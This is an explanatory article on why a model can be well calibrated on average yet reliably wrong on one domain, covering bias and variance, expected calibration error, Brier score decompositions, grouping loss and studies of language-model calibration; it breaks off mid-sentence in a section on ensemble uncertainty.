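# Why a well-calibrated model can be reliably wrong about a domain

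## Random error, systematic error and calibration

A model that attaches a probability to each of its answers is calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Weather forecasters used this standard long before computer scientists applied it to neural networks and then to large language models. The standard concerns an average over many questions, so a model can meet it and still err in the same direction on questions about one subject, such as Colombian law. The older distinction between random and systematic error explains how, and two bathroom scales can illustrate it.

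A person who weighs 70 kg owns two scales. Scale A is right on average, but its readings have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from their own average) of 1 kg. Scale B reads 2 kg heavy on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 kg. Five readings on B might be 72.1, 71.8, 72.0, 72.2 and 71.9, and anyone who did not know the true weight would think B was the better scale.

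Each reading is the true weight plus a fixed offset $b$ plus a scatter $r$ that averages zero. The squared error is then $b^2 + 2br + r^2$. The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

The mean squared error is $0^2 + 1^2 = 1.00$ for scale A and $2^2 + 0.2^2 = 4.04$ for scale B. If the owner averages 100 independent readings, the variance is divided by 100 but the bias doesn't change, so A's mean squared error falls to 0.01 and B's stays at about 4.00. The average from A gives her weight to within about 100 grams, while the average from B is still about 2 kg off, even though its random error is only about 20 grams.

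The third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology* (VIM), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that in replicate measurements "remains constant or ...", and random error as the component that "varies in an unpredictable manner". According to the notes to these definitions, random error is the difference between a reading and the average of infinitely many replicates, so its size can be estimated from the readings alone. Systematic error is measured from a reference value, which has to come from outside the instrument. The owner of scale B has to put a trusted weight on it to learn that she should subtract 2 kg, because her readings alone don't reveal the error.

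### What the average runs over

Both definitions depend on the phrase "replicate measurements", and what counts as a replicate is partly a choice. *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that a "random" component may become a "systematic" one, and the reverse, when the same quantity is used for a different purpose. This happens routinely in clinical laboratories, where an analyser's offset drifts from day to day. All the blood samples measured on Tuesday share one offset, but over a month the changing offsets add to the long-run standard deviation. Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss (2025) show in *Distinguishing Constant and Variable Bias in Systematic Error* that the long-run variance is the within-day variance plus the variance of the daily offsets. They object to the common view that a varying bias turns into random error over time. Their objection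 is reasonable for an individual patient, whose result carries the full offset of the day it was measured.

Studies of language models average over at least three different things. The first is repeated answers from one fixed model to one question, which vary because the model picks its words partly at random. The second is copies of the model trained from different random starts or on different draws of data. Statisticians usually mean this kind of average when they speak of the bias and variance of a learning method. The third is different questions to which one fixed model assigned the same confidence, which every calibration check pools.

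The same mistake can be systematic in one sense and random in another. Suppose a model is asked for a time limit in Colombian procedure and gives the same wrong number in all twenty samples. Across repeated answers, the error is as systematic as scale B's. If five more copies of the model were trained and each gave a different number, the error would be random across copies, an accident of one training run. People using the deployed copy would still get the same wrong number. If the question is pooled with 99 others that the model answered at 80% confidence, the mistake may be one of the twenty expected at that confidence, and a calibration check would not reveal a problem. Conversely, a model's answers may vary between samples on every question, so that no particular mistake repeats, while the model is systematically overconfident, claiming 90% confidence on a class of questions where it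 scores 60%.

A model can therefore be reliably wrong in two ways. The milder is overconfidence across a class of questions, where the model might state 90% confidence, be right 60% of the time, and show about the same gap on the next batch from that class. The more severe is giving the same wrong answer every time. Neither implies the other, since a model can repeat a wrong answer while giving it only 30% confidence. Repeated wrong answers are a particular threat to methods that estimate confidence from the agreement between samples. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* and list this among the conditions that undermine it, because the method gives high confidence to an incorrect answer that the model keeps producing. They saw no sign that the problem was systematic in their own tests, which used multiple-choice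 and arithmetic questions.

### Measuring calibration

In the notation of Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, a predictor $p$ assigns a probability $p(x)$ to each input $x$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 or 0. For a model's confidence in its answers, $y = 1$ means that the answer is right. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it uses,

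$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v.$$

Calibration is useful because it lets people act on a forecast's probabilities. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet is a loss of 0.9, so a person who knew the true chance of rain would carry one whenever it was at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, and her average loss will be exactly what the forecast leads her to expect. But one calibrated forecaster can give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30% without contradiction, because each figure is how often it rains on the days that forecaster groups together, and the two group days differently.

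Older writers called calibration "reliability" or "validity", according to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025), which credits the first calibration plots to the forecasting researchers Murphy and Winkler. The name "reliability" survives in the reliability diagram, which groups answers into bands by confidence and plots the share correct in each band against the band's mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence.

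The arithmetic is easy to follow when forecasts have very large errors. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They removed 13 after an audit. The model settled nine of the other 87, with proofs formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

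| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share solved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.513 before rounding. This is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each band weighted by the number of answers in it. A simpler measure is the calibration gap, which is the average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, or 0.617 − 0.103 = 0.514. The two are nearly equal here because the model is overconfident in every band. But a model that is 10 points overconfident on half its answers and 10 points underconfident on the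 other half can have an ECE of 0.10 and a calibration gap of zero.

ECE also depends on where the bands begin and end. Without bands, a tiny change in confidence can change ECE sharply. If a model answers one question rightly and another wrongly, each with a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is zero. If the confidences change to 0.499 for the right answer and 0.501 for the wrong one, each value has only one outcome, and the ECE jumps to about 0.5. Gopalan and Hu want a measure that does not change sharply when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%. ECE does not meet this requirement, so small differences in ECE between models deserve little weight.

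### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches that share. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

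The conjecture forecasts discriminate fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use those ratings to decide which problem to give the model first, but would be badly misled if they used them to predict how many it will settle. Derr and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a system that Wisconsin schools use to predict which pupils will graduate on time. Its probabilities do not match the graduation rates, but the pupils it labels high-risk do graduate less often than the rest.

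The opposite case is a forecaster that always states the base rate. If it rains on 30% of days, forecasting "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one day from another. The table shows how the three properties can vary separately, using three hypothetical models that give the same 1,000 answers and differ only in the confidence they state. Each model gets 700 answers right, 450 on the 500 easier questions and 250 on the 500 harder ones. The last column is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, for which lower is better.

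| Confidence on easier / harder questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 / 0.5 | 70% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 / 0.6 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The model in the bottom row is overconfident by ten points everywhere but still has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated constant forecaster. Raising every confidence by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so its AUROC equals that of the model in the middle row. On the conjectures, a forecaster that answered "10.3%" all 87 times would have had an ECE of zero, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.093, compared with the model's Brier score of 0.351.

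The Brier score is a mean squared error, and it splits in two much as the scales' error did:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - p)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p - p^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(y - p^*)^2],$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability for each input. If the true probabilities in the example are 0.9 and 0.5, the second term is 0.17 for all three models, and the first is 0.04, 0 and 0.01 from top to bottom. Gopalan and Hu label the two terms "bias" and "variance", as many authors do, but the words have shifted. Their bias term counts errors in either direction, including those of the constant forecaster, who is 0.2 too low on the easier questions and 0.2 too high on the harder ones, and whose errors cancel over the whole set. The variance term is the randomness of the outcomes themselves, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, as opposed to the epistemic kind that comes from not knowing $p^*$.

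Real models can become more like the constant forecaster. Müller and colleagues point out that when a model's confidences collapse into a narrow range near its average accuracy, the ECE stays low even though the confidences are nearly useless. They therefore print the full reliability diagram beside every ECE.

### How well calibrated language models are

A language model's confidence can mean several things. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, the confidence it states when asked, and signals such as hedging or refusal. Agreement between repeated samples is another possible measure. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

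The evidence of good calibration is strongest for base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on the meaning of answers, regardless of wording. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. When the same models reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems, they were no longer well calibrated.

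Developers then train a base model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which tends to make it less well calibrated. Müller and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of open models, up to 20 in all. After instruction tuning, many put nearly all their probability on a single option whatever the question, though the Mistral models were a notable exception. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated their probability on one option, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept theirs spread out and stayed about as well calibrated as their base versions, or better. The comparison is observational, and Müller and colleagues say that they cannot tell which step of training is responsible. The conversational format may play a part. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von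 der Wense cite evidence that tuned models are markedly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

Agreement between samples held up better. In Müller and colleagues' tests, the more often a tuned model reached the same final answer in ten attempts, the more likely that answer was to be right, even on long scientific problems. This is in tension with what Nakkiran and colleagues found for step-by-step mathematics. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Müller and colleagues summarise their comparison by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bands, which can be high even when every band is overconfident by the same amount.

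Stated confidence is the signal users see, and the results for the newest commercial models are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. The paper concludes that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but the Brier scores are weak evidence for this because the top two are equal to three decimal places and the measure mixes calibration with discrimination. The signed gaps between stated confidence and accuracy are easier to interpret, and they show that Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

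A single model's calibration can vary widely between sets of questions. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a calibration gap of 0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, where some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by almost 30. On question-answering tasks in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, with an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of those were right, a gap of about 16 points. On the conjectures, the gap for the Ultra version was 51 points. That last figure probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favours problems it overestimated. Even so, "calibrated on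 average" describes a model on a particular set of questions, and good calibration on one set is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares older and newer commercial models as judges of whether a text is faithful to its source, and finds that the newer models' verdicts agree better with their stated confidence. This shows only that the newer models are more consistent, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

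Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration figure. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The exception they name is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which documented how training on human feedback affected that model's calibration. The reports on later releases dropped the practice.

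## How errors on one class of inputs disappear in an average

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 80% confidence. It gets 84% of the 900 general questions right, but only 44% of the 100 questions on Colombian law.

| Questions | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 900 | 756 | 84% | −4 points |
| Colombian law | 100 | 44 | 44% | +36 points |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0 |

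The model is perfectly calibrated. Its reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, and its ECE is zero. Yet if a lawyer in Bogotá relies on the model's stated 80% confidence, more than half of the answers she gets will be wrong.

The errors cancel because the model answers 36 more general questions correctly than its stated confidence implies, and 36 fewer legal questions. There are nine times as many general questions, so four percentage points of underconfidence on them, which few people would investigate, offset 36 points of overconfidence on the legal ones.

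The model could get every legal question wrong and still have 800 right answers in total, if it got 800 of the other 900 questions right (88.9%). In general, a model calibrated at confidence $c$ can get every input in a class wrong, provided that the class makes up no more than $1-c$ of the answers at that confidence. That limit is a fifth of the answers at 80% confidence and a twentieth at 95%.

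The 1,000 answers contain ample evidence of the problem. If the model's accuracy on Colombian law were really 80%, a sample of 100 answers would contain about 80 right ones, with a standard deviation of 4. The model got 44 right, which is nine standard deviations lower. Grouping the answers by subject would reveal this, but a calibration check groups them only by confidence, which is the same for all 1,000.

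### Three parts of the squared error

The first term of the Brier score, the squared distance between the confidence $p$ and the true probability $p^*$, itself has two parts. Let $c$ be the share of right answers among all the answers given with the same confidence. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-p^*)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(y-p^*)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

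*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) takes this decomposition from earlier work by Kull and Flach and uses it to measure what a calibration check misses. The decomposition holds because, among answers with the same confidence, $p$ and $c$ are constant and $p^*$ averages to $c$, which makes the cross term zero.

Calibration loss is the average squared distance from the diagonal in a reliability diagram. Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among answers that share a confidence, so it is zero only if all those answers were equally likely to be right. Irreducible loss is the randomness of the outcomes.

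If 84% and 44% are taken as the true probabilities for the two kinds of question, the three terms in the example are

$$(0.80-0.80)^2 = 0,$$

$$0.9\,(0.80-0.84)^2 + 0.1\,(0.80-0.44)^2 = 0.0144,$$

$$0.9 \times 0.84 \times 0.16 + 0.1 \times 0.44 \times 0.56 = 0.1456.$$

They add up to 0.16. The next table compares this case with one in which the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question and one in which it gets every legal question wrong.

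| Accuracy, general / legal | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.16 |
| 84% / 44% | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.1456 | 0.16 |
| 88.9% / 0% | 0 | 0.0711 | 0.0889 | 0.16 |

The Brier score is the same in every row, so it cannot reveal the problem either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues make the same point about a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15. Its probabilities may be the best possible if the outcomes are that random, or poor if the outcomes are almost fully predictable.

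Developers often correct a model after training by learning a mapping from its stated confidence to a better-calibrated value, but this does not fix the problem. The mapping gives the same new value to every answer with the same stated confidence, so it can remove calibration loss but cannot reduce grouping loss. In the example, it would leave all 1,000 answers at 80%. Stating 84% on general questions and 44% on legal ones would lower the Brier score to 0.1456.

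Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows $p^*$. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They take inputs with similar confidence, divide them into regions and compare accuracy across regions. The estimate misses any variation within a region. If the model in the example always got the same 44 legal questions right and the other 56 wrong, a further 0.0246 of the loss listed as irreducible in the table would actually be grouping loss.

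Chance has the opposite effect and raises the estimate, because even randomly chosen groups differ a little in accuracy. Suppose every answer had an 80% chance of being right, and someone divided the 1,000 answers at random into 100 groups of ten. The differences between groups would look like a grouping loss of about 0.016, which is larger than the real loss in the example. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract the amount that chance alone would produce.

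### Domains too rare to move the average

In the example, the model's errors on Colombian law stay hidden only because it is underconfident elsewhere. A rare domain doesn't need this help.

Suppose 1% of the questions a model receives are about Colombian law. It answers everything at 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time on other subjects, but only 30% of the time on this one. Its overall accuracy is $0.99 \times 0.90 + 0.01 \times 0.30 = 0.894$, which gives a calibration gap of 0.6 points. In a test of 1,000 answers, the standard error of the accuracy (the typical size of its chance variation from one test to another) is

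$$\sqrt{0.894 \times 0.106 / 1000} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about one point. The gap is smaller than the noise. A tester would need about 10,500 answers for 0.6 points to amount to two standard errors, and would still not know which questions were responsible.

The Brier score does little to reveal the error either. It is 0.0948, of which grouping loss contributes 0.0036 and calibration loss less than 0.0001. But such a test would contain ten legal questions on average, and scoring those separately is enough to expose the problem. The model's 90% confidence implies nine right answers, but it gets about three. If its accuracy on these questions were 90%, the chance of three or fewer right answers would be about 1 in 100,000.

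Errors in a domain with 0.1% of the traffic are harder to catch, because a random test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing none from it. But a subject that is rare overall may be nearly all that one user asks about; a law firm in Bogotá, for example, would encounter the 60-point gap every day.

### Evidence from real models

The arithmetic shows that an average can conceal such errors, but not how often it does. Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for them in 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of the same kinds of object in other forms, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. For each confidence band, they used half the images to choose how to divide them into regions, and the other half to compare accuracy across those regions.

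Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated overall but still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. Accuracy was a poor predictor of grouping loss. ViT L-16, which has a different design, was only slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt but had less grouping loss.

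They found a similar pattern in text. They trained BART, a 2019 language model, to recognise five topics in Yahoo Answers questions, then tested it on those topics and five new ones. Grouping loss appeared on the new topics, before and after recalibration, but not on the familiar ones. Likewise, the image classifiers had little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. These results are mildly reassuring about inputs like those in the training data, but the method gives only a lower bound, so it cannot rule out grouping loss.

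Averaging can also hide errors when the test data resembles the training data. In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kelly and Smyth (2023) trained a neural network to predict cardiovascular disease, using a dataset of 70,000 patient records. They recalibrated it and tested it on 15,000 records it had not seen. Its ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when patients are grouped by confidence, was 0.74%, and its reliability diagram was almost on the diagonal. When they grouped the patients by age instead, the average gap was 2.04%. The model was underconfident by five points or more for some younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones.

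A second network, which predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, shows how recalibration can hide errors. Before recalibration, it was nearly 100% confident for people of every age, and both its ECE and its error by age were 20.67%. The best of the standard corrections cut the ECE to 1.65% but left the error by age at 9.59%, with a gap of about 23 points at the worst age. The correction lowered confidence by roughly the same amount for everyone, which left the network overconfident for people between 35 and 65 and made it underconfident for everyone else, so the two errors cancelled in the average.

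Kelly and Smyth prove that if a model is overconfident at every confidence level and every age, its ECE equals its error by group. The two can differ only when the model is overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. In an extreme case with two possible answers, a model states 75% confidence on every input, but is always right on half of them and right only 50% of the time on the rest. Its ECE is zero, but its error by group is 25 points. With many possible answers, the error by group can approach 50 points.

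Grouping inputs by a feature does not always reveal a larger error. A recalibrated model that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative had an ECE of 1.73%, but its calibration error was only 0.37% when the reviews were grouped by length. A tester who used only that grouping would have thought the model better calibrated than it was.

The best-known example for language models is now mostly of historical interest. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. They measured its confidence with SelfCheckGPT, which repeats the question and checks how much the answers contradict each other. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all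 Indian and Chinese people. It was also somewhat worse for less famous people.

Even so, the estimated grouping loss was less than 2% of the Brier score. Like ECE, grouping loss is an average over all inputs, so a small group of inputs contributes little to it, however badly the model does on them. Someone who looked only at that number would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem is common but uneven. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) examined twelve language models on four benchmarks, without specifying in advance which groups of inputs to compare. In many model-benchmark combinations, the model was overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident on others. In other combinations, the model erred by about the same amount on all inputs, so an ordinary calibration check would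 have been enough. A benchmark result for one model is therefore weak evidence about where another model's errors lie.

They also built an artificial dataset to show how completely such errors can cancel. The true probability is higher than the model's confidence in one cluster of inputs, lower in a second, and equal to it in a third. Where the model's confidence is 50%, the true probabilities are 73%, 27% and 50%. The overall reliability diagram looks nearly perfect, but separate diagrams for the first two clusters show large errors.

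Clinical prediction provides a real example, though the numbers are very small. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026) studied deaths among stroke patients in northern Israel. The researchers fitted a model to 487 patients using age, sex, stroke severity and a blood marker of inflammation, but not whether the patients were Jewish or Arab.

| Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed | Observed ÷ predicted (95% interval) |
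|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 25.4 | 31 | 1.22 (0.86–1.73) |
| Arab | 15.6 | 10 | 0.64 (0.35–1.19) |
| All | 41.0 | 41 | 1.00 |

The totals agree, but the model predicts too few deaths in one group and too many in the other. The evidence for these errors is weak, since each group's interval includes 1 and the difference between the groups is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$). The match in the totals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tested the model on the same patients they had fitted it to.

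A hidden error can also be too small to matter. *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* (2026) reports that its equation showed no systematic error overall in a separate set of patients. The equation overestimated risk in people over 80, but few people that age go on to dialysis or a transplant, and the absolute differences between predicted and observed risk were small.

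### Whether such a model counts as calibrated

The example model passes the calibration test that researchers normally apply, a reliability diagram or an ECE, despite its 36-point gap on Colombian law. Some readers will object that such a model is "not really calibrated", and it does fail a stricter definition, under which a classifier's probabilities must match the "true probabilities of correct class assignments". Perez-Lebel and colleagues included that definition in a collection of loosely worded ones from well-regarded works. Under the stricter definition, a low ECE would no longer show that a model is calibrated, but reliability diagrams and ECE would still detect only what they detect now.

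Averaging can conceal a lack of knowledge. As *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out, a predictor that cannot distinguish inputs with different true probabilities may still be calibrated on their average. Suppose one box holds fair coins and another holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. A forecaster who cannot tell the coins apart and says "50% heads" for every one is calibrated on both boxes. She knows all there is to know about the chances of a fair coin landing heads, but almost nothing about how a given coin from the second box will land, even though its outcome is certain.

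But the better standard cannot require calibration on every possible group, because any model that makes mistakes will fail on the set of its own mistakes. In the example, the 200 wrong answers form a group with 80% confidence and no right answers. A useful standard has to be limited to groups that someone can identify before checking the answers, such as questions on one subject or patients over 80.

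Ordinary calibration is still useful to people whose questions come from the whole mix of inputs. In Gopalan and Hu's example, a person who uses a calibrated forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella does as well as the forecast leads her to expect, but only on average over all the days. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows how this guarantee can fail within groups, using an example in which doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%.

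| Patients | Predicted risk | Number | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

The predictions are calibrated overall. Of the 50 people at a predicted 80%, an average of 4 men and 36 women have the condition, 40 in total, and the 20% group is calibrated too. Following the model is also better overall than treating everyone or no one. But the doctors treat ten men whose risk is below the treatment threshold and leave untreated ten women whose risk is above it. Treating all the women and none of the men would be better for both groups.

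### From calibration on all inputs to calibration on each input

The stricter standards differ in how much information they take into account besides the confidence. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, write them as one condition with an extra variable $A$. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v,\ A = a\,] = v$$

for every confidence $v$ and every value $a$. The choice of $A$ determines how strict the condition is.

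| What $A$ contains | Standard | Result in the 900/100 example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Global calibration | Met exactly |
| The subject of the question | Calibration by group | Missed by 4 and 36 points |
| The input itself | Individual calibration | Depends on the true probability for each question |

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) defines group calibration for a list of groups that the tester chooses in advance, and a much stronger version that covers every group above a given size. Multicalibration is another intermediate standard. It requires calibration within each group of a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap.

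Finer groups require more checked answers. Estimating an accuracy near 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 answers per group. Dividing questions into general and legal therefore requires about 500. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a question is in Spanish or involves a date, define 1,024 combinations, and checking them all to that precision would take about 256,000 answers.

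At the far end, $A$ is the input itself. Once $x$ is fixed, $p(x)$ is fixed too, and the condition becomes

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x\,] = p^*(x).$$

An individually calibrated model must therefore give the true probability for every input. Its calibration loss and grouping loss would both be zero, leaving only irreducible error. Medical statisticians call this ideal "strong calibration", and Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) say in the subtitle of *A calibration hierarchy for risk models* that it "occurs only in utopia".

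Testing for strong calibration can easily mislead. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) applied a statistical test of it to a leading skin-cancer classifier. The classifier failed on both datasets, but they had set the tolerance to zero, so any deviation in any group counted as a failure. With enough data, almost any real model would fail such a test. Their more useful finding is that age was the patient characteristic most closely linked to the errors. The classifier's AUROC did not reveal this, since on the larger dataset it was similar for people under 50 (0.942) and older people (0.951).

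Each input usually has only one outcome, so if the model states 80% and gets a question wrong, the true probability of a right answer may have been 80%, 44% or zero. We would expect 800 right answers out of 1,000 if every question had an 80% chance of being answered correctly, but we would also see that total if the model was bound to get 800 of the questions right and the other 200 wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) makes the general point that data do not single out one set of individual probabilities, so a tester cannot calculate them and compare a forecaster's figures with them.

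*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) presents grouping as the practical way to handle the unknown probability for a single input. The tester replaces that probability with the observed rate among inputs that share some property, so the rate depends on which property is used. A question on Colombian tax law might belong to one group with 44% accuracy and to another, of tax questions from all countries, with 75%. Both rates can be correct, and neither has to be the true probability for that question.

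A forecaster can sometimes achieve individual calibration, in a technical sense, by randomizing its forecasts. But *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) warns that nobody can interpret those forecasts as correct probabilities. *Local Calibration* (2021) cites the conclusion that individual calibration is impossible to verify for a forecaster that always gives the same forecast for the same input.

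A tester can estimate the probability that a language model answers a question correctly by asking it the same question 100 times and counting the right answers. But counting them requires knowing the right answer, so the method works only for questions on which nobody needs the model's confidence.

Comparing two forecasters is easier than showing that one knows the true probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* describes Sandroni's 2003 result that a forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities can still pass any test that a forecaster who knows them is guaranteed to pass, whatever the outcomes. Researchers later found tests that can distinguish the two when both forecast the same events. In the running example, a second model that stated 84% on general questions and 44% on legal ones would have a Brier score of 0.1456 on the same answers, against 0.16 for the first.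 A tester could see from these scores that the second model was better without knowing the true probability for any question.

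## What a model's uncertainty estimates leave out

In the examples so far, someone found the hidden errors by grouping checked answers by subject, age or another feature. Many researchers try to predict errors without checking answers, by estimating how much of a model's uncertainty comes from gaps in what it has learned. If that estimate were high for questions on Colombian law and low for the rest, a lawyer in Bogotá could set aside the doubtful answers. Such estimates catch some errors, but they measure how much different versions of a model disagree, so they miss an error that all the versions make.

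### Noise and ignorance in a coin toss

A coin can illustrate the difference between aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the outcome) and epistemic uncertainty (not knowing the true probabilities). If the coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, and heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of one toss is $\theta(1-\theta)$.

Someone who knows that a coin is fair has an uncertainty of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ about the next toss, all of it aleatoric, so seeing more tosses won't reduce it.

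Suppose instead that she knows nothing about the coin and considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She still forecasts heads at 50%, and her total uncertainty is still 0.25. The average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ over the possible coins is 0.167. The other 0.083 is the variance of $\theta$, which is epistemic uncertainty that she can reduce by tossing the coin. After nine heads in ten tosses, her forecast rises to 83% and the epistemic part falls to 0.011.

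Now suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time, but she is certain it is fair. She also forecasts 50%, and no number of heads will change her mind.

| Coin | Noise she reports | Epistemic part she reports | True noise | Squared error of her forecast probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, and she knows it | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unknown bias | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.167 on average | 0.083 on average |
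| 90% heads, believed fair | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

With the unknown coin, the epistemic uncertainty she reports equals the squared error she should expect, if her assumption about the possible coins is right. With the coin she wrongly believes is fair, she reports zero epistemic uncertainty because she has ruled out the truth. Her total of 0.25 is still correct, but 0.16 of it comes from her mistaken belief, and she counts it as noise.

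### How an ensemble separates them

A Bayesian neural network applies the reasoning about the unknown coin to the network's internal settings, or weights. It assigns a probability to each possible setting of the weights, given the training data. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so researchers use approximations. A popular one is the deep ensemble, a handful of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a noise variance.

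Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) criticise these methods in *Position*, and give the formula that most of them use to divide the uncertainty about a prediction $\hat y$ at input $x$:

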